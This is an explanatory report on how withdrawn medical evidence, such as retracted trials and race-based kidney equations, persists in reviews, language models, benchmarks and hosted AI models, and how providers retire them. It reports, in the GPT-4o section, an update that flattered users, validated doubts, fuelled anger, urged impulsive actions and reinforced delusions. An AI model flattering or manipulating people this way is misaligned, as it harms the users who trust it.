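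A 2006 review of drugs that prevent nausea after surgery pooled 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron and found a clear difference between the two drugs. Sixteen of those trials were later retracted, and the remaining three show no clear difference. The review's estimate of how often droperidol causes dizziness came from eight trials, all since retracted. A 2014 guideline that drew on the review described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established. That may well be true, but the review's dizziness estimate no longer supports it.

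Xu and colleagues traced 68 seriously affected reviews to 157 guidelines and similar documents. They conclude that a single retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, and that each of those reviews contaminates almost three guidelines. These averages exclude the three-quarters of the 1,330 retracted trials that didn't appear in any meta-analysis the team found. Using an affected review doesn't necessarily make a guideline's advice wrong. The 2014 guideline, for instance, did not use the comparison between droperidol and granisetron. The study didn't examine prescriptions, so it can't show how many patients received a different treatment.

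Xu and colleagues report that most of the affected reviews were never corrected, but they give no rate. *The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2022) gives rates for a smaller set of 98 retracted trials. Among publications that had used a trial before its retraction, 6 of 130 reviews (5%) and 2 of 18 guidelines (11%) later corrected their results. The median correction came more than two and a half years after the retraction.

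Many authors used trials that journals had already retracted. In the VITALITY study, 38% of the reviews were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted. Kataoka and colleagues found 86 reviews and guidelines that had used an already retracted trial in their analysis, 77 of them without any warning. None of the 77 had been corrected when the researchers checked. The retraction had typically come more than two years before the review or guideline was published.

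Cochrane, which publishes many of the most trusted reviews, has begun to work through its own backlog. In 2026 it described a system that matches a public database of retractions against the trials in its reviews. Editors contact each affected review's authors and add a note warning readers while someone checks whether the conclusions still hold. Cochrane doesn't let authors simply delete the retracted trial, because the review would then get a new publication date, which would suggest that they had also searched for newer evidence.

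Cochrane also has not set a threshold for retracting a review. Some of the people it consulted thought a review should be retracted if 15% of its data came from a retracted study, others wanted more than half, and others thought that including such data would rarely justify retraction on its own. Cochrane can use the note without settling this disagreement first.

### Why doctors keep a reversed practice

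Payment is the usual explanation with the best direct evidence. In 2002, hospitals began to receive extra payments for using activated protein C, and use rose significantly. Use fell significantly after the payments ended in 2004. International guidelines recommended the drug in 2004 and again in 2008, but Kahn and Le found no consistent change in use after either recommendation, or after a 2005 trial of the drug. Their before-and-after study covers only one drug, and the payments began soon after its launch, when use would probably have grown anyway, though the fall after 2004 is harder to explain without the change in payment.

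There is also good evidence that many people don't know when a paper has been retracted. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites an analysis in which more than 94% of biomedical citations made after a retraction didn't mention it. Kataoka and colleagues point out that PubMed, the main index of medical papers, can take a long time to show a retraction, and that some journals' own pages make it hard to find. If guideline authors cite a review that includes a retracted trial, checking their own reference list won't reveal the problem, because the trial isn't on it. Chatbots may also spread retracted findings by repeating them in their answers.

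Ignorance is much less likely to explain why tight glucose control stayed in use. NICE-SUGAR was a large and prominent trial, and the immediate fall in low glucose readings suggests that at least some units had heard about it.

Doctors may plausibly have doubted the new evidence, but the usage data don't record what they believed. A surgeon could reasonably have argued that the Leuven result still applied to heart patients with one nurse each. That argument doesn't work for the many American units that had medical patients and ordinary staffing levels, because the Leuven trial had been a poor guide for them from the start.

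Quality measures may have added to the problem. *Quantity Over Quality* reports that an American programme for improving surgical care adopted strict glucose control as a measure because of the Leuven trial, and that hospitals began to apply it to other patients too. Two specialist societies recommended tight control for critically ill patients in 2007 and 2008, just before the trial that overturned it, and national guidelines did not advise against it until 2011. A hospital that relaxed its target in 2009 would have gone against some of the standards it had been told to meet. The timing fits this explanation, but none of these studies compared hospitals subject to the measure with hospitals that were not.

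Habit is the most common explanation and the hardest to test. The trials of changed defaults show that people tend to keep a preset value, but here there was no preset. Gershengorn notes that fewer than three in ten patients with severe lung injury at several hospitals were getting smaller breaths nearly ten years after a good trial showed that these save lives. So intensive care is slow to take up new practices as well as to give up old ones, and attachment to the old practice can't be the whole reason. "Habit" may be little more than a name for whatever the other causes don't explain.

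None of this evidence directly supports fear of lawsuits as an explanation. The glucose and sepsis studies used hospital records, which would not show whether doctors feared being sued. That fear could also push doctors either way. A doctor might worry about departing from a recommended target, but after 2009 a death from low blood sugar under tight control would have been harder to defend in court. Comparing places with different malpractice laws would be one way to test whether the fear matters.

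### The case for waiting

Before 2001, many doctors thought that high blood sugar in a very sick patient might be a protective response to stress. The Leuven trial overturned that view, and NICE-SUGAR later overturned Leuven's result. The Australian and New Zealand units that had ignored recommendations to follow Leuven did not need to change after NICE-SUGAR. In 2005, a researcher measuring how quickly hospitals accepted the Leuven result would have counted those units as slow.

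Niven's thesis found that when researchers retested findings from adult intensive care, they reversed 49% of them. In 21 of those 35 reversals, the practice had first appeared beneficial. The rate for all findings is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to retest results they already doubt. Even so, a doctor who waits for a second trial before adopting a promising treatment will often avoid a mistake. The defibrillator recommendations support the same caution, since experts revised them after some patients died with settings that had not been tested on their devices.

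This argument for waiting is stronger for adopting a treatment than for abandoning one. Waiting to adopt tight control leaves patients on ordinary care, but waiting to abandon it exposes them to a practice that the best available trial has linked to more deaths. American units were least cautious where caution could have helped most, since they steadily took up tight control on one hospital's evidence and kept it after a trial four times as large pointed the other way.

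Gershengorn proposes letting enthusiasts adopt a treatment early only if they also collect data, publish the results whether good or bad, and stop if the treatment fails. European regulators did something similar with activated protein C, which they authorised under exceptional circumstances. They later made its continued sale depend on a new trial, so patients could get the drug while researchers tested whether it worked. Nobody owned tight glucose control, so a regulator had no one on whom to impose such a condition.

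Delay is also easier to defend when the new evidence is weaker than the old or when the old practice does little damage. Neither was true of tight glucose control in 2009. In 2023, researchers were still planning to pool patient-level data from the trials, so they evidently thought there was more to learn. That was a good reason to keep studying tight control, but not to keep using it as routine care.

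## Language models that repeat withdrawn medical formulas

Chatbots can repeat withdrawn formulas as well as retracted findings. A language model learns by predicting text, and much of the text about race-based kidney equations dates from the years when experts still recommended them. Papers, textbooks and program code included the 2006 and 2009 versions long before the kidney task force withdrew its support for them. The withdrawal produced far fewer documents and changed none of the old ones. A retraction notice is usually a separate page, so a model may train on many copies of a paper but on its retraction notice only once or never.

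In laboratory software, a programmer can find the line of code that contains the equation. Training spreads what a model learns across its parameters, so there is no such line to correct.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found a pattern that partly fits this account. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. Models did steadily worse on more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the point where their training data ended. This is plausibly because newer guidance appears less often in the training text.

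But the amount of old text can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy on questions about earlier recommendations was only 25% to 54% of the accuracy on current ones. If the amount of text alone determined the answers, the earlier recommendations should have been easier. Many of the "current" guidelines in the test were years old, though, so other texts had had time to repeat them.

### The 2023 tests of race-based equations

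In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked all 45 answers from each chatbot for discredited claims about race.

All four chatbots made race-based claims. When asked "How do I calculate eGFR?", both ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended using race in some of their answers, although the question had not mentioned it. Bard responded when the question said "estimate" but not when it said "calculate". For lung capacity, race-based answers appeared only when the question specified a Black man or woman. In one of these answers, GPT-4 gave normal values for Black people that were 10–15% lower than those for White people.

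The kidney result is better evidence than the lung result that a withdrawn default persists. The task force had recommended the new kidney equation 20 months before the tests began in May 2023. The American Thoracic Society had withdrawn its support for race-specific lung equations only one month before they began, so text about that decision is very unlikely to have reached the models' training data. Omiye and colleagues ran each question only five times and were looking for any harmful answer, so their study shows that the problem occurred but not how often.

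### Applying a formula without stating it

When a doctor enters a patient's details and asks for an eGFR, the answer shows only the number. The doctor can't see the race term and object to it, as they could if they had asked how to calculate eGFR and been given the formula.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this second case in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They gave three models the age, sex, creatinine and race of 20,000 simulated patients and asked for an estimate of each patient's kidney filtration. They then fitted the answers to an equation of the same form as the 2009 one to work out how much each model added for Black patients. The 2009 equation adds 15.9%. GPT-4 added 15.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.8%.

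Suppose a White patient's estimated kidney function is 55. For a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine, GPT-4 would give about 63 and Claude about 67, both too high to meet the threshold for kidney disease. Gemini would give 55. The prompts stated the patient's race but did not ask for any adjustment.

The models' estimates differed from those of the 2009 equation. GPT-4's averaged 111.7, compared with 97.4 under that equation and 92.7 under the 2021 one. GPT-4 had apparently picked up the race adjustment without reliably reproducing the rest of the formula. A hospital would therefore have to submit pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's race and compare the answers. It couldn't find the problem by matching results to known equations, as Cusick and colleagues did at Stanford.

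These models date from 2023 and 2024, although the study appeared in April 2026. The difference between Gemini and the other two suggests that training on old medical text doesn't inevitably produce the adjustment, but Han and colleagues could not tell what Google had done differently.

### Whether newer models have fixed the problem

On the 721 guideline questions, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Its predecessor GPT-4.1 did about the same, at 71.1% and 16.9%. The older GPT-4o chose the outdated recommendation only 7.6% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" to 37% of the questions. Among answers that matched either the current or the outdated recommendation, the outdated share was 14% for GPT-4o, 19% for GPT-4.1 and 18% for GPT-5. GPT-5 gave more current answers than GPT-4o mainly because it answered more questions.

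Much of the problem therefore remains in newer models when they answer from training alone. It is less clear whether they still use race in kidney and lung estimates, because none of the later tests repeated the 2023 questions on models from 2025 or 2026.

Models are also poor at recognising retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models ran offline, and their training data extended at least nine months past the retractions. They wrongly answered no for 82% to 88% of the papers. They falsely claimed a retraction in only 28 of almost 49,000 answers about sound papers.

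Many of the wrong answers said that the text provided did not mention a retraction, so the models may have searched only the abstract and not used anything learned in training. Thelwall suggests that the models may also have stored the news of a retraction without linking it to the paper's title and abstract.

In an earlier test, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had questioned, 30 times each, without asking about retraction. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. This is closer to ordinary use, since few people who ask for a summary of a paper also ask whether it has been retracted.

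Tools with access to outside sources did better, but still not well. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Hammer (2026) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which their makers market to researchers, did not answer all five correctly for any paper. Hammer suggests that some of these tools use fixed databases that miss recent retractions, which would give them the same fault as an old analyser with a built-in equation.

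A low count of answers based on retracted papers can also be misleading. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. But ChatGPT was the best at finding the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek may have rarely used the retracted papers because it failed to find them.

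### Tests that reward the old formula

Developers compare models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), some of which contain withdrawn formulas. MedCalc-Bench covers 55 medical calculators, with 20 cases for each. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) raised concerns about the version, use or coefficients of 16 of these calculators. Guidelines have replaced four of the 16, but the benchmark still counts the old results as correct, and these four account for about 7% of the score.

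The benchmark includes the MDRD kidney equation. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) gives a programming example for that equation that multiplies the result by 1.212 if the patient is Black. The example illustrates errors in the coefficient for sex and treats the race term as correct. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) instructs the grader to look for missing adjustments that a formula requires, and lists race among the common ones.

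This is reasonable if a question names the old equation and tests only arithmetic. It becomes a problem when a developer trains or selects models on the total score, because reproducing the old formula then counts as progress.

Updating a benchmark can introduce mistakes too. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) describes more than 20 corrections, one of which replaced an outdated liver score. The benchmark's version of the 2021 kidney equation had used 0.7 for men instead of 0.9. That error would give the 50-year-old man in the earlier worked case an eGFR of 42 instead of 56, and a model that correctly answered 56 would have lost the point.

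*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that would push developers to keep their systems from citing retracted papers without a warning. The score is 1 minus the share of supporting citations that refer to retracted papers without a warning, so an AI research system with two such citations among 20 would score 0.9. Since retracted papers are rare in most fields, a high score means little unless the test includes topics where they are common.

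### Supplying current documents

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and adds current documents to the question. In principle, a hospital can update the answer by updating the document collection.

The test most favourable to a model gives it the right passage, so it doesn't have to search. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and text from the new guideline for each of 1,709 changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases. Its answer was clinically correct in 91.6% of cases, but included everything important in the revision in only 77.9%.

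Most of the remaining 22% probably did not return to the old advice, because a response could also fail by omitting a detail. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that the researchers studied more closely, kept outdated content in 5.9% of its responses. Telling it to prioritise the new evidence reduced that to 4.3%. It had particular trouble when one recommendation replaced another, as with the kidney equation. It recognised 94.5% of these replacements but fully applied only 41.1%.

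Results are less consistent when the system has to find the document itself. In tests by Guan and colleagues, the effect of search tools on accuracy ranged from a 3% fall to a 14% gain. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that a single plausible but false document could mislead AI research agents on tasks they had previously solved. An uncorrected review or an old hospital protocol could do the same without anyone planting it.

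The model still contains the old answer and can give it whenever the search fails or doesn't run. None of these studies measured how often rewording a question brings the old answer back.

A developer can also connect the model to a calculator that computes the formulas. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues had small Qwen models pick out a patient's values from a note and pass them to hand-written functions. About 97% of answers were correct on the 22 calculators they had programmed. With this approach, the equation is in ordinary software, where a programmer can find and replace it, though someone has to keep the functions up to date. The model must also call the calculator every time, however the doctor phrases the request.

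### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes outdated or retracted material before training begins. Han and colleagues call for research on the effects of including or excluding inaccurate and biased material, but they did not test this. There is therefore no measured effect of filtering on answers to either the original question or a reworded one.

Filtering would be difficult for the same reason that retracted trials persist in medical reviews. A developer could use a public database to find retracted papers, but would miss the reviews, textbooks and web pages that repeat their results. The kidney equations would be harder to filter, because journals did not retract the papers that introduced them. A filter that deleted every mention of the race term would also delete the articles explaining why experts withdrew it. Labelling old text with its date and status might work better, but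 that is also untested.

### Editing or erasing a fact

A developer can also try to change one fact in a finished model. Fact editing aims to replace an answer, while unlearning trains the model to stop giving it. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested unlearning on 141 claims from retracted papers. They wrote two differently worded sets of questions about the claims, used one for unlearning and tested the model on both.

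One unlearning method cut the open model OLMo's rate of exact answers from 88% to 45% on the wording used for unlearning, but only from 85% to 78% on the other wording. So the model still usually repeated the old claim when the question was worded differently.

Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress particular phrasings. In one exception among their results, a different method cut Llama's exact answers from 85% to 33% on the trained wording and from 76% to 13% on the other wording. But it also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 65% to 51%, and a developer could hardly accept that loss in a patch for a few bad papers. Unlearning also supplies no replacement, so a model that stopped giving the 2009 equation would still need to learn the 2021 one.

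### Further training

In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared retrieval, fact editing and further training on one small model, Qwen3-4B. They used cancer guidelines as the new material and tested the model by having it stage 1,992 cancer cases. They also used HealthBench Professional to check whether the model could still handle clinicians' general questions.

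| Version of the model | Correct cancer stage | General medical score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Retrieval, two methods | 59.6% and 60.0% | 0.177 and 0.195 |
| Fact editing, two methods | 57.9% and 63.8% | 0.087 and 0.099 |
| Further training, four question formats | 61.5% to 64.8% | 0.237 to 0.263 |

Both editing methods cut the general score by more than half. Further training did best, particularly with a format that made the model match several similar patients to a shared list of answers. The gains carried over to cases the model had not trained on, a harder test than reworded questions. But even the best version got more than a third of the stages wrong, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many of those errors followed older guidance.

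Huang and colleagues also ran the models on an older lung cancer test whose answers they describe as largely outdated. The best retrained version's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, which would be a good sign if the lost points came from questions where the guidelines had changed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1% and 85.1% on the same test. Either these much stronger models still give many of the old recommendations, or the answer key is less outdated than the researchers believe.

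Training a new model from scratch would let a developer change both the data and the later training, but a new version doesn't automatically lose old recommendations. GPT-5 chose outdated guidance almost as often as GPT-4.1 did. To find out whether a particular formula is gone, a developer would have to test each new version, both by asking for the formula and by asking for a patient's result.

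## Replacing models that customers reach through an API

A corrected model doesn't help customers until they use it. When customers reach a model through an API, it runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can replace it or switch it off for everybody at once. The kidney task force never had that power over the 2006 equation, because each laboratory holds its own copy and only its own staff can change it. The nearest medical case is Xigris, the sepsis drug that Eli Lilly took off the market.

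Providers keep old versions running for months or years after releasing a successor, partly to give customers time to test the replacement. How long a fault lasts therefore depends on the provider's rules and on how strongly customers object to retiring the old version.

### How a hosted model changes or ends

Every API request names a model, and some names are aliases that the provider can point at a different version. According to Google's Gemini API changelog, the alias "gemini-flash-latest" switched to a preview (an early release) of Gemini 3 Flash on January 21, 2026, and moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash by May 19. A customer who used the alias changed models twice in four months without editing any code. Google Cloud's *Model versions*, which covers a separate service for businesses, describes aliases that always point to the latest stable version, so the two services treat aliases differently.

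A dated name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" keeps a customer's software on one version of the model. Undated names are harder to interpret. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer using a dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether the undated name would still work after the dated one was shut down. OpenAI lists both names for shutdown on the same day, December 11, 2026.

With most providers, requests to a pinned version fail once it is retired. The application stops working until the customer chooses a replacement. On the Gemini API, Google often sends the requests to a newer model instead. Since October 8, 2026, for example, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The application keeps running, but on a model the customer may never have tested.

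Automatic routing reaches even applications that nobody maintains, so it is the better way to deliver an urgent correction. But people may mistake a change of model for a change in the world. Miller and colleagues feared a similar mistake with kidney equations. If a hospital uses a model to count possible drug reactions in its records, the count could jump overnight and lead staff to look for a medical cause.

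Routing can affect cost and speed too. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, includes a warning about Gemini 4 Argon. From December 15, 2026, nine weeks after Argon's general release, Google will route Argon requests to Gemini 4 Carbon, which can cost more and respond more slowly because it can do more computation on complex tasks.

### Written policies and actual notice

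OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. It retires a fine-tuned model on the same date as its base model.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring any publicly released model. It also publishes the earliest retirement date it expects for each current model, usually a year after release. Google Cloud says it will announce a retirement date once the next stable version is out, but it sets no minimum notice period.

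Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells models from many developers through its Bedrock service and generally sets its own retirement dates. In *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS promises a year of availability and six months' notice for models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most newer models get six months' notice and others get 45 days. GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms instead.

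The table compares these promises with the notice that customers of some recent models received.

| Provider | Promised notice | Model | Announcement and cutoff | Actual notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-5 | June 11 to December 11, 2026 | 183 days |
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027 | 92 days |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30 to November 30, 2026 | 61 days |
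| Google (Gemini API) | No minimum found | Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2 to December 1, 2026 | 29 days |
| AWS | 6 months | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 8, 2026 to April 8, 2027 | 182 days |

OpenAI gave half the notice its policy promises for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It may have written the current rule after announcing those retirements, or it may have relied on its safety exception, but it gave no reason in its notice. Anthropic gave one day more than it promised. It used to give longer notice, with 181 days for Claude 2 and 189 for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but it has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025.

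Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro customers conflicting messages about the model's future. On September 18, 2026, it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said that the models were not deprecated and would run until further notice. The deprecation notice came 45 days later.

Providers sometimes postpone a retirement. An earlier version of the Google Cloud page gave June 17, 2026 as the end date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer with live systems pointed out that the newer models were still previews. Google Cloud later moved the date to October 16 at the earliest. According to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google Cloud gave an image model a longer extension, moving its retirement from October 2, 2026 to March 15, 2027. It announced that change 18 days before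 the original date. Extensions like these help customers who aren't ready, but customers also learn from them that a retirement date may slip.

Customers can also keep using some models after the company that made them retires them. Anthropic's own service stopped running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, but AWS customers can use it until April 2027, possibly at a higher price from January. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, and AWS scheduled its shutdown in one Canadian region for November 27, 2026, sixteen months later. If Anthropic found a fault in an old model that AWS still offered, switching it off on Anthropic's own platforms would not stop AWS customers from using it.

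Other companies can drop a model before its developer does. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its coding assistant 25 days' notice that the model would be removed on June 1, 2026, more than seven months before OpenAI's own cutoff. Chat apps can also drop a model before the API does. Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to leave the menu in Anthropic's chat app in mid-May 2026, six months before API access was to end.

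Finding the remaining users is much easier than it was for kidney equations. Anthropic customers can download a file that breaks down their usage by model and by API key, the credential that identifies each application. The file records the requests themselves, so it doesn't depend on anyone's labelling, as a laboratory's result code does. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so a program can check for approaching retirements.

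### Why a more accurate model can make things worse

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a customer tests both versions on 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 930, but 40 of the new version's 70 mistakes are negative flips.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 860 | 40 | 900 |
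| **Old model wrong** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Total** | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new model fixes 70 errors and introduces 40, so it makes 30 fewer overall. If every error is equally harmful and nobody checks the answers, the customer should switch.

Most customers who have used a model for a year know something about where it fails and have built checks for those cases. Suppose the old model makes 100 errors, and staff catch 80 of them by reviewing the kinds of case it tends to get wrong, so 20 reach the public. The new model makes only 30 of those errors but adds 40 new ones. The same reviews catch 24 of the 30 old errors and none of the 40 new ones, which occur in cases that nobody thought needed review. The new model makes fewer errors overall, 70 instead of 100, but 46 of them reach the public, more than twice as many as before.

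The customer has to find the flips before it can fix this by redesigning the reviews. OpenAI advises running representative requests through both models and comparing the outputs. Comparing only the total scores would show a rise from 90% to 93% and hide the flips. Even a case-by-case comparison can miss them if the sample is small. If 4% of cases flip, a random sample of 50 would contain no flips about 13% of the time. A language model can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so the customer should run the old model twice to see how many apparent flips are due to chance.

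In guideline tests by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 gave more current recommendations than GPT-4o but also about twice as many outdated ones. It must therefore have given outdated advice on at least 50 of the 721 questions where GPT-4o had not.

Not all of these are strictly negative flips, since GPT-4o often answered "I don't know". The distinction may not matter much to a hospital, although a doctor who gets no answer looks up the guideline, while one who gets a confident outdated answer may follow it.

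Beyond that test, much of the evidence is anecdotal. In a forum thread titled *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer reported that one Gemini 2.5 preview was the only version that did a particular task reliably. The developer wrote that Gemini 3 Flash gave made-up answers 90% of the time, and cited thousands of logs as evidence. People whose upgrades go smoothly seldom post about them, so such complaints can't show how common regressions are. Providers could help by publishing flip rates, but the retirement pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS give none for the replacements they recommend.

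Replacing a model can break a customer's software even when the new model's answers are just as good. Many customers set the temperature parameter, which controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change it from its standard value. A customer who moves from Claude Opus 4.5 to the recommended Opus 5.5 and keeps such a setting will get errors until someone edits the code.

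### The removal of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and they did not have to install or change anything. By comparison, the fastest of the big laboratories had needed five months to change its kidney equation.

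Few people can have grown attached to the flattering version in three days, but many ChatGPT users were furious in August 2025 when the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. API customers kept their access. Willison (2025) records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first promised to bring the model back for subscribers, then announced its return for everyone who paid on August 12. Altman wrote that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever did retire the model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him calling it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for work.

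On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced February 13 as the date for GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT. Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice". Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3, but only in their custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

OpenAI justified its decision by saying that newer models had gained the warmth and creativity people missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people preferred it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, the share among those who could choose it was higher. Paying users also had to select it from a menu, and the trials of changed defaults in medicine suggest that many people accept whatever comes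 up first. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had the previous spring would be half a million people.

In February 2026, OpenAI ended API access only to the GPT-4o alias that followed the ChatGPT version, although VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* gave the impression that developers would lose the model itself. Two dated versions remain available through the API until January 14, 2027, seventeen months after GPT-5 appeared. Standard API access to them will end for everyone that day, whereas a third of surveyed laboratories had still not adopted the 2021 kidney equation after about seventeen months. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to some developers who want a retired model for longer.

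*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to save GPT-4o. In 402 posts (27%), users expressed personal attachment to the model, and 93 (6%) combined attachment with dependence on it for work. One user called the loss of the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to losing the choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

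*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,400 posts. Around 30% were about experiences of the model or trust in OpenAI, and just under 10% were about users' rights and AI governance. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and an English-speaking user who complained that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. Posts from a protest can show why people objected, but they can't be used to estimate what share of customers objected.

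Some people saw the protest as a reason to retire the model. VentureBeat reports that one critic, Terre, thought GPT-4o was unsafe because it mirrored people's emotions and reinforced delusions. On this view, the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) is also sceptical of the protesters. It suggests reading the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a considered judgement that the newer models were less capable, and notes that no known published study had measured whether the users' claims were true.

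Terre identifies a problem that medical defaults don't have, since people don't become attached to a kidney equation. But the argument goes too far if it treats every protest as a symptom of attachment. A business whose carefully tuned system stopped working overnight would have had the same complaint if the model had been cold and strictly accurate. Longer notice would have addressed that complaint but done little for the people who had lost what felt like a friend.

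### What happens to a model after retirement

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that users then have to migrate and that researchers lose access to models they were studying. It also sees risks to safety and, in case models have interests that matter morally, to their welfare. The company has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. According to Hong's title, it also interviews models before retiring them.

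A preserved model could help repair past harm. If Anthropic found that an old version had given people bad advice, it could rerun the original questions on that version to work out which answers the fault had affected, provided someone had kept the questions. Transplant programmes did something similar when they used old creatinine results to correct patients' waiting times.

Outsiders can't retest a model while it is unavailable. Anthropic has retired every version of Claude that Omiye and colleagues could have used for their 2023 test of race-based equations, so another team could put the same questions only to its successors. That would show whether the fault persists in newer models, but not how often the original gave race-based answers. The 2023 study was too small to establish that rate.

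### When pinning helps and when it hurts

Pinning protects customers from updates like the one OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025. Software pinned to a dated version of GPT-4o would have kept the behaviour its owner had tested. In the example of 1,000 cases, pinning gives the customer time to find the 40 flips and redesign the reviews before any flips reach the public. Some customers, such as a manufacturer that has built a model into a regulated medical device, have little choice but to pin.

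But a customer who pins the old model also keeps the 70 errors that the new model would have fixed. If one of them is a withdrawn medical rule, such as the race adjustment that Han and colleagues found in GPT-4's kidney estimates, pinning preserves it just as an old analyser does, except that the provider will eventually switch the model off.

A notice period therefore gives customers time to test the replacement, but it also lets a known fault continue. OpenAI's six months is short by medical standards for a small inaccuracy, but it would be far too long for a model that encourages delusions, and the safety exception in OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period. Research on de-adoption suggests setting different periods for different degrees of harm, which neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's does.

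Providers can at least stop an old version from spreading during that time. Google did so when it limited Gemini 2.5 to existing users, and AWS closes a model to new customers as soon as the notice period begins. AWS may also cut off existing customers after 15 days without activity, so a company that runs a model once a month could lose access. In the replacement model from the first section, closing a version to new customers sets d, the share of new units on the old default, to zero. Use of the old version then declines as customers move, and any remaining use ends on the retirement date.

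When OpenAI and Anthropic retire a model, they usually announce a date and a recommended replacement but don't list the model's known faults. Customers therefore can't tell from the notice whether the model gives dangerous advice or has just become expensive to run. A careful customer will use the whole notice period to test the replacement, which is sensible if the old model is only expensive but harmful if its advice is dangerous.

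## Updating AI inside medical products and vendor contracts

When a provider retires a model, it notifies the companies whose software sends requests to it. If a hospital uses the model through a product it bought, the notice goes to the product's vendor. The vendor then has to choose a replacement, test the product again and get each hospital to install the new version before doctors there see any difference.

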